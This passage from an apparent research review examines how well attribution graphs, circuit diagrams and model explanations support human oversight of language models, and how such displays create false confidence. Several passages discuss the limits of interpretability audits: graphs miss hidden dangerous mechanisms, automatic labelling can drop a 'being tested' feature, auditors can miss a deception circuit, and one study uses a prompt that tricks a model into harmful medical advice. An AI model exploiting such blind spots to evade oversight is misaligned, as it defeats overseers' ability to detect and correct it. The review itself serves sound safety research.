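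Even a successful intervention may have more than one explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The first result alone might suggest that the region is essential for singing, but silencing it also disturbs other regions. In language models, other components can partly compensate for one that researchers have disabled, so a small effect may understate that component's importance.

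Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they think a component does, then predict which other parts of the model should change and which should not. The addition experiment partly meets this standard, because suppressing the last digits left the estimate of the total mostly unchanged. The experiment doesn't show exactly how the model calculates the last digit when one of the digits is missing.

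### Two circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit diagram may also be only one of several that account for the behaviour equally well. Chen and colleagues looked for parts of GPT-2 that could perform indirect object identification with all other connections set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Each circuit assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the other name in every test sentence.

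They then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. They found the same pattern in other tasks and with other search methods. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many that can perform the task and should not be called *the* mechanism.

However, the small overlap seems to matter a great deal. A circuit with just 11 shared connections was right more than 90% of the time, and one with three was right 86.7% of the time. When the researchers removed all three from existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When they prohibited all three in a new search, they found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. These results suggest a common core, but the researchers could find good circuits without the three connections if they treated sentences with the two names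 in different orders as separate tasks. Removing any one of the three from the full model also barely affected it, while removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and also found that GPT-2's circuits differed systematically with the order of the names. In Pythia, another small model, the circuits depended more on details of wording. A single diagram for the whole task may therefore combine several mechanisms that the model uses on different sentences.

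These experiments concern components such as attention heads, not the features in attribution graphs. They also show which parts of a model can do the task on their own, but the full model may do it differently. Making an attribution graph involves no such search, because the transcoder and the prompt determine the arrows. But the graph can change with a different transcoder, as in the Copenhagen example, or with different pruning or grouping. An overseer can have more confidence in a mechanism that appears in several versions of the graph.

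### Showing why the model looked where it did

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), added the missing information about attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the activations at the current token and at the earlier one. Because the activations at each token are approximately a sum of features, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

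score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · M · kⱼ

Here qᵢ is the contribution of feature *i* at the current token, kⱼ is the contribution of feature *j* at the earlier token, and M is a table of the head's weights. The researchers list the feature pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend to the earlier token. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

This explains much more of the "Aunt Sally" example, where heads work in the same two steps as those that continue A B C A B with C. First, some heads activate a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle on "Sally". Then other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the question about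 the war, the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes still hid part of how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

The extension has drawbacks. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. A high score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because attention depends on the other tokens' scores too. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders. The effects of features through the MLPs are then no longer simple products, so they may apply only to the prompt being studied.

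Other researchers approach attention differently. Franco and colleagues identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. They use a single run of the original model without replacing any part of it, which avoids replacement errors. For 63% of these signals in GPT-2, a language model could write a description that fitted reliably, but for only 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the attention calculation into a few interpretable parts, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for studying what individual heads do.

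Draye and colleagues changed the model itself. They continued training two language models with a penalty for each connection between tokens, until fewer than 0.5% of the connections remained. The models predicted text almost as well as before, and fewer attention heads contributed to each arrow in an attribution graph. A developer who can deploy the simplified model may find this useful. A clear graph of the simplified model is weaker evidence for an auditor who has to judge the original, because the extra training may have changed how the model works.

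### How often the method gives insight

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, an estimate made before the method was extended to attention. They chose the published examples from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They report that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. These estimates don't show whether other people can read the graphs correctly.

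A graph that lacks an expected mechanism is often hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for a planned rhyme before the start of the line in about half of them. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

Attribution graphs can miss dangerous mechanisms, which limits what a safety audit can conclude from them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and that attribution graphs would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If an auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that failing to find problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe.

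## Can people read circuit diagrams and attribution graphs correctly?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated how quickly a trained person can understand an attribution graph, but not how often that person understands it correctly. A researcher could measure this by showing people a graph, describing a change to the model and asking them to predict what the model will do.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results in *ADAG* that could be used to score such a test. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted the neurons involved into labelled groups. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off the group "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead, as a careful reader might predict. When they switched off the group "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the most likely answer at 52.7% and "Oklahoma"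 rose to 22.1%, although a reader would probably expect "Austin" to disappear.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no controlled experiment on how well people read attribution graphs, such as one comparing how well groups with and without a graph predict or judge what a model does. The evidence comes from one small study without a comparison group, experiments on other displays, and general research on diagrams.

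### ELIA: 18 students and a circuit graph

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a web application with three pages about OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One page has a heatmap of how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. Another compares the prompt with the model's typical activations on tasks such as translation, mainly in a three-dimensional PCA plot. The third, the circuit page, has a graph in the style of Lindsey and colleagues, with features arranged by layer and thicker lines for stronger influence. Users can open a smaller view with only one feature's connections.

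Each display has a written explanation next to it. A second AI model writes the explanation from a picture of the display and a summary of its data.

The participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. In about an hour, each student used all three pages, rated them for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. Novices therefore averaged less than half a wrong answer each across the nine questions.

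The ratings varied more. The PCA plot got a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity, while the heatmap got a 3 for ease of use, the lowest median in the study. Students rated the circuit page above the heatmap page overall, but in interviews they often described the main circuit graph as overwhelming. They preferred the smaller view of one feature's connections.

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped beginners understand nearly as much as experienced users did. The study can't establish this, or show that the graph helped anyone. No group answered the questions without the displays, so some of the answers may have been obvious without them. Scores were also so close to the maximum that a much better display could hardly have raised them. The small variation in scores also explains why experience made little measurable difference.

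The text beside each picture makes the result even harder to interpret, because a student could have read the explanation and ignored the graph. Students also frequently relied on the person running the session for context. A researcher would need to compare groups given only the graph, only the text, both, or neither to separate these influences.

Some of the text was also doubtful. Of 308 claims about the circuit displays, 297 passed an automatic check built by Eidt and Feldhus. The check compares specific claims with the data behind the display, but for vaguer ones it asks the AI model that wrote the text whether they are plausible. One claim that passed was that high activations suggest the model is confident in its answer. A feature's activation doesn't show how likely the answer is, so a student could have learned something false from a passage marked as verified.

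The paper's example is also easy. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the graph's labels include "country-related terms" and "geographical references". A reader could guess most of this from the prompt without following any of the graph's lines. Testing people on a graph of a mechanism they didn't expect would be more informative.

### A controlled study of a different display

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a display of a model's internals, though not an attribution graph. The display, also called PatchLens, is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell lists the words the model would favour if it had to make its prediction at that layer. This technique is called the logit lens. Users can also drag a cell from one prompt into the same layer of another, which is called activation patching. For instance,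 a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after the user drags in a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson about the parts of a language model. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average, and the other group got 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. PatchLens may have taught people less than Transformer Explainer or about the same amount, but it's unlikely to have taught them much more.

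The study's questions covered general facts that both tools could teach, for example that a model writes one token at a time, so people could answer them without reading any particular grid correctly. The study does show that people without training will experiment with a model's internals. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one entirely new prompt, compared with 1 of 29 using Transformer Explainer.

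Knowing what to conclude from an experiment may be harder. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens. Nine of the ten who completed it found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but participants struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. An overseer with an attribution graph faces a similar problem, because the graph covers only one prompt.

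### When the graph shows written reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a graph helps people find mistakes. The graph shows reasoning that a model wrote, however, not what happened inside the model. The experiment presented solutions to school maths problems in four formats: plain text, interactive text, an interactive program-like list of steps, and an interactive graph with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them.

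The 125 undergraduates in the analysis each checked ten solutions in one format. Nine of the ten contained a deliberate error. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
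| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because someone who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and the graph group beat the plain-text group on it by 19 percentage points.

Most of that gain may have come from features other than the graph. All three interactive formats had a summary of the problem, a consistent colour for each quantity and controls for moving through the steps. Interactive text had these features without a graph, and beat plain text by 13 points. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in correct verdicts between the three interactive formats, or in time between any two formats. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time,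 so at least two of these are probably misprints.

The graphs were much simpler than most attribution graphs. Each solution had four to seven steps, and a student could check any step by doing the sum. The results may carry over to a diagram with a few supernodes if readers can check each arrow, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit from a graph with hundreds of nodes.

### How size and crossings affect reading

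Many pruned attribution graphs have hundreds of nodes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) pruned graphs of Gemma 2 2B. About 585 features remained when they kept the nodes that accounted for 70% of the influence, and between 40 and 80 remained when they kept those that accounted for 40%. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to an image generator. Its pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes when explaining a feature in the image-processing part of the model, and 493 when explaining one in the text-processing part.

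Experiments on other kinds of graph suggest that this is too many for some tasks. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem et al., 2004) compared diagrams in which lines join the nodes with matrices. A matrix is a table with a row and a column for every node, and a mark in a cell shows that the two nodes are connected. People used both to answer seven kinds of question about random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes.

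When a graph had more than 20 nodes, people did better on most tasks with a matrix than with a diagram. On the largest graphs, they correctly identified the node with the most connections 57% of the time with a matrix and 25% with a diagram. They could tell whether two nodes were directly connected 92% of the time with a matrix and 66% with a diagram. The participants already knew this kind of diagram but had never heard of the matrices, so familiarity can't explain the matrices' advantage.

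Diagrams were better than matrices for finding a path between two nodes. On graphs of 20 nodes, 99% of people succeeded with the diagram and 70% with the matrix. But with 100 nodes, only about half succeeded with either.

*Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) found node-link diagrams more useful than matrices, even for a network of 258 nodes. The network linked cooking ingredients that recipes often combine. Across ten tasks about connections, online participants were more accurate with the diagram on five and less accurate on two. The network had only about four links per node, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study. Participants could also zoom in, move nodes and highlight all of a node's links by pointing at it.

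Attribution graphs can be much denser than the ingredient network. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 arrows would have about 67 arrows per node, roughly 16 times as many. If the results carry over, an overseer will find it hard to read such a graph without software that highlights or hides arrows. A matrix may be better for questions such as which feature influences the most others. Okoe and colleagues also cite a study in which matrices worked better than diagrams for comparing graphs whose links had different strengths. An overseer would have to make this kind of comparison to find out why a model answered two similar prompts differently.

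Crossed lines also make graphs harder to read. In experiments in the 1990s, Helen Purchase found that reducing crossings helped people more than other layout changes, such as removing bends or making the graph more symmetrical. In 2002, Colin Ware, Purchase and their colleagues found that people took longer to find the shortest path between two nodes when other lines crossed that path or when it had sharp turns.

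Designers can't always rearrange an attribution graph to remove crossing arrows. A node's position often shows which token and layer its feature belongs to, so moving the node could make the feature appear to belong to a different token. Letting readers select a path and hide everything else would probably work better. The students' preference for ELIA's smaller view is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that they read that view more accurately.

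### What arrows lead people to believe

Arrows also affect how readers interpret a diagram. In a 2006 paper, Julie Heiser and Barbara Tversky had students describe diagrams of mechanical devices, such as a bicycle pump, with or without arrows. Students who saw no arrows mostly described the parts and how they were arranged, while those who saw arrows described how the device worked, step by step. In another experiment, students who had read about how a device worked were more likely to draw it with arrows than students who had read about its structure.

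Readers of an attribution graph will probably see a sequence of causes and effects. The graph's makers intend this, but each arrow is only an estimate. An arrow that researchers have confirmed by changing the original model usually looks the same as an untested one. Designers could use dashed lines for untested arrows, though someone would have to check that readers notice the difference and take it into account.

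People can also see cause and effect in data that show only a correlation. In three online experiments in 2020, Cindy Xiong and colleagues showed people simple correlations, such as one in which students who ate breakfast more often tended to have higher grades. Many participants agreed that one thing caused the other, and they agreed more strongly after seeing a bar chart or a sentence than after seeing a scatter plot with a dot for each student. In general, displays that combined the data into fewer groups gave a stronger impression of cause and effect.

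A diagram with five supernodes might similarly seem more conclusive than the graph of several hundred features it came from. The analogy is loose because merging features differs from averaging students' grades, and nobody appears to have tested whether it holds. A researcher could test this by showing one group the supernodes and another the full graph, then asking both how sure they are that suppressing one node will change the model's answer.

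### Do machines group and label features as well as people?

Patel and colleagues report that annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Their automatic method costs about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features. Overseers who want to study many prompts will therefore probably read graphs that a machine has grouped and labelled.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by testing them on additional prompts, typically four or five. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seems to prepare the model to say "capital". A reader who saw only the Dallas prompt might think it detects "is", because it was most active on that word. On the other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", each time shortly before "capital".

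They compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on the Dallas graph, the only one for which they had both. The human version has 21 features in five groups, and the automatic version has 458 in eight. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified the features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features.

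The two methods were therefore about equally good at this task, but the comparison covers only half of each swap, because there were no human versions of the other states' graphs and the features to suppress always came from the automatic method. Birardi and Paulo also counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked. In other subjects, where they had no human groups, the automatic groups changed the answer as intended in 78% of swaps between book authors, 42% between company founders and 19% between painters.

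Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions with a language model's. Both used the same examples to describe eight groups that people had already selected from a circuit for the Dallas question. Another language model then used each description to predict which input words activated the group and which output words the group promoted. For inputs, the average correlation between predictions and actual results was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the language model's. For outputs, it was 0.65 and 0.81, respectively. The language model had an advantage because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts at each description. The scores also measure how useful the descriptions were to another AI model, which may differ from how useful they would be to a person.

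A label can mislead even when it accurately describes the words that activate a group. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Llama 3.1 8B into giving dangerous medical advice. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced the share of harmful answers from 28% to zero. Arora and colleagues think the group is involved in following instructions in general, but an overseer might conclude from the label that the model gives harmful answers because it treats the request as an urgent reminder.

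Patel and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. They compared these automatic groups with the human groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to identify which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 81 to 83% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, 67% for human groups, and 22% for random groups. In another test, it had to identify the texts that activated a group's features, and was right about 82% of the time for both human and automatic groups.

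The automatic method has an advantage in the first test because it forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People sometimes group features for reasons that these descriptions leave out, such as similar arrows to later nodes. Patel and colleagues' system ignores the arrows, as well as each feature's layer and position in the prompt. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too broad to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

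Its instructions tell the language model to produce "a cohesive attribution graph" that highlights the prompt's main meaning, and to leave out groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the model's likely answers. This should make the graph easier to read, but it could remove what an auditor is looking for. For example, if a model has a feature that represents being tested, and that feature is active while the model solves a maths problem, the system might leave it out as irrelevant to the problem. A list of the most influential ungrouped features beside the diagram would give the auditor a chance to notice it.

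## When does a display raise confidence without improving judgment?

When a display is easy to read, people may wrongly think they understand the model. Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake long before attribution graphs existed.

### Feeling that you know how something works

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower, apparently because they discovered steps they couldn't fill in. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

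The illusion was much stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. Someone trying to name the capital of a country either remembers it or notices that they can't. But people can understand a lock at many levels, so someone who knows that the right key turns the cylinder can feel that they know how the lock works, even if they know nothing about the pins inside.

The illusion of understanding was strongest for mechanisms with visible parts. People can work out much of how such a device works while looking at it, and they seem to mistake this ability for knowledge they already have. An attribution graph also shows a mechanism's parts, so it could have the same effect, although the experiments used household devices, not models. An overseer can check her understanding by putting the graph away and writing down what the model will do if someone switches off a supernode.

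### Data scientists who could not explain their charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists used two public tools for explaining models. The models predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The tools' charts showed how much each piece of information, such as age or education, contributed to the predictions.

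The researchers first watched 11 data scientists, each using one of the tools. They had built six problems into the exercise, mostly by altering the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

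In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names so that the least important information appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably, often because of their general experience with such models rather than anything in the charts.

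Few people could explain what the charts showed. Every chart had an axis for a score that measured how much a piece of information raised or lowered the prediction. Depending on the type of chart, 1.9% to 5.6% of people described this axis accurately, and about half misunderstood it completely. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. People can pick out the third-longest bar in a chart without knowing what its length means, which may be one reason they felt they understood.

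People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and rated the model as less ready, but there were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show that the charts made people more willing to deploy the model, only that nonsensical charts didn't make them less willing. Participants' confidence had some basis, since those who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more of the simple reading questions correctly (a correlation of 0.49).

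### A chart of a chatbot's personality

The tools in that study explained predictions made from tables of data. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display based on a language model's activations. The participants were members of the public designing their own chatbots by writing system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The display was meant to show what personality each prompt would produce.

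The researchers first had to find a direction in the activations for each trait. For empathy, they gave a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, some prompts that asked for compassion and others that asked for detachment. They averaged the model's activations over each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, b, that points from detachment towards empathy. If a is the list of activations at the end of a user's prompt, the prompt's score for empathy is:

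s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. For example, if each list had only two numbers, b could be (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would then score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A negative score would mean the prompt's activations point towards detachment.

The eight directions each had a trait at either end, for 16 traits in all. The display, called a sunburst, was a ring with one wedge per trait. A higher score made the wedge longer, and users could point at a wedge to see a percentage and a short description.

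To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write prompts that requested each trait at five levels. The requested level accounted for between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It accounted for about 56% for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This is evidence that most of the scores reflect the trait levels requested in a prompt, but it doesn't show how the chatbot then behaves in a long conversation.

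In the experiment, 80 people each wrote a prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. Then 42 saw the sunburst for their prompt, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could talk to the chatbot for ten minutes and go back to change the prompt.

People liked the sunburst, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05, but it didn't change what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar trait scores. They were no more satisfied with the result than the other group and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

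The sunburst group did report more trust in the chatbot at the end, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. Ten independent comparisons with no real effects would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The sunburst group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the display, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed.

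The study suggests false confidence but does not establish it. People predicted the traits only before they saw the sunburst, so nobody knows whether their judgment improved afterwards.

### What the misjudged traits prove

Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated. The researchers take this as a sign that people need such displays.

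However, the researchers compared the predictions with the scores from the activations, not with the chatbots' behaviour. Suppose a participant rates her chatbot's empathy as 8 on a scale from 0 (unempathetic) to 10 (empathetic). If 5 is neutral, her rating is 60% of the way from neutral to the empathetic end. If her prompt's score is 40%, this counts as an overestimate. But on the researchers' scale, 100% was the highest score they obtained from artificial prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. She couldn't have known this, and she may have had a different idea of a perfectly empathetic chatbot.

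Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so two people could make the same prediction about equally empathetic chatbots and only one prediction would count as wrong.

People had a good sense of which prompts would score higher. Their predictions rose with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The misjudgments show that people's predictions differed from the model's internal scores on average, but they don't show that people would be surprised by what their chatbots did.

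One participant's experience suggests that the display can give a useful warning. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, the sunburst indicated that the chatbot did not prioritise these, and the chatbot then gave them false information. To find out how often this happens, researchers could have people rate the finished conversations without seeing the scores, then check whether the sunburst, the users' own predictions or both together best matched the ratings.

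An earlier display let users make this kind of check themselves. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed what a chatbot's activations implied about its user, such as age, gender and education. Users could also change these internal estimates and see how the answers changed. Karny and colleagues say the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent and improved users' experience. Like the sunburst ratings, these benefits are users' own reports and don't measure whether users could predict what the chatbot would do. But users know their own age, so they could see at once when an estimate was wrong. With the sunburst, they would have to talk to the chatbot for a while to find out whether it was sycophantic, and might not notice even then.

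### When understanding a model lowers trust

More trust is a problem only if the model doesn't deserve it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested displays of a clearly untrustworthy model, which recommended whether to give people loans. In a test, the model approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. The 818 participants, most of them not experts, saw seven of its decisions, each explained by a chart or table. They answered questions about how the model had made its decisions, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

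Across six existing kinds of display, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain the link, since understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers controlled for it. A person who can read the chart sees that an applicant's sex affected the decision and concludes that the model is unfair.

Three further experiments changed one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

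| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact numbers to a display that had left people to infer them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the display to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two experiments, trust changed as it should. People trusted the biased model less when they could read its decisions more easily, and they trusted a fairer model more. A researcher who measured only trust would have counted the exact numbers as a failure, even though they helped people see a real fault.

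The third experiment is more worrying because a more complicated display made people trust the model more, even though the model was the same and they understood its individual decisions almost equally well. Kaufman and colleagues complicated the display by adding graphs of how the decision would change if the applicant's information were different. An auditor might well ask for such graphs, so a designer could raise trust this way without meaning to mislead anyone.

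People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the model correlated at only 0.33 with how well they did. They trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan.

The study is good evidence that a display can lower trust for a good reason, but this probably depends on whether readers can recognise the fault. Bias against women is unusually easy to recognise from a chart with a row for sex, and some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it had that information. Few faults in a language model's internals would be so obvious.

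### Does a written explanation help?

Many displays now come with text written by a language model, as ELIA's circuit graphs do. Three studies from May 2026 tested written explanations of answers or predictions, two on people and one on language models. None of the explanations described a model's features or circuits, so these studies can only suggest how people might respond to text beside an attribution graph.

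In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge a model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The study had five groups of 25 people.

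| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

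Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted more of both the right and wrong answers, while people who saw the model's reasoning accepted more right answers but not more wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

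Arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, but each group gave only about 100 verdicts on those answers. With so few verdicts, chance alone would produce a 7-point gap between two groups about three times in ten. The idea is promising but needs a larger test.

People's ratings of helpfulness show misplaced confidence more clearly. They said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's reasoning, even though a model had written the argument afterwards with instructions to defend the answer. When people found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and gave correct verdicts on 56%. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct on 67%. Most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so rejecting them was usually correct, and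 the higher accuracy doesn't mean that confusing text improves judgment. But people who felt they had followed the reasoning were often mistaken about whether the answer was right.

In a larger study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, they rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

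The explanations made no clear difference to people's accuracy or to how well their confidence matched it. People given neutral explanations did follow GPT-4o's predictions more often than people given none. This could have improved their accuracy, since roughly 70% of the predictions were right, but much of the increase seems to have been on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues did not plan the analysis of wrong predictions in advance, so it needs confirmation. Text meant to be extremely persuasive slowed people down and did not clearly make them follow the predictions more often, possibly because they found it unconvincing.

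In this study, neutral explanations made people rely more on the AI without making their decisions more accurate. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the increased reliance.

The third study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to assess forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In four tasks, adding a well-written explanation to the figures it was based on did not clearly improve the models' accuracy.

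The fifth task was to recognise unreliable forecasts. The researchers had given the forecasting model false figures for previous weeks, too low in the cold months and too high in the warm ones. The judges identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations correctly described how the model had used the false figures, but did not indicate that the figures were unusual for the season. An explanation can therefore describe a model's calculation accurately and still make people less likely to notice a bad result.

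Explanations had a mixed effect on the language models' confidence. In one experiment, adding the explanation did not clearly raise it. In another, the matching explanation raised it from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5, which is unlikely to be chance. An explanation written for a different week raised it to 3.90, a borderline result, and the effects of the two explanations did not clearly differ. Similarly, Shymanski and colleagues found that people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured than the language models were, but nobody has run these tasks with people.

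### What might reduce false confidence

Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of using research on model internals for safety, and say it can come from either partial or incorrect understanding. The auditors in their example had a partial understanding, because they examined only 30% of the model and found no deception circuit there. An overseer who believed the label on the "coffee" feature, which also responds to "coffin", would have an incorrect one. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

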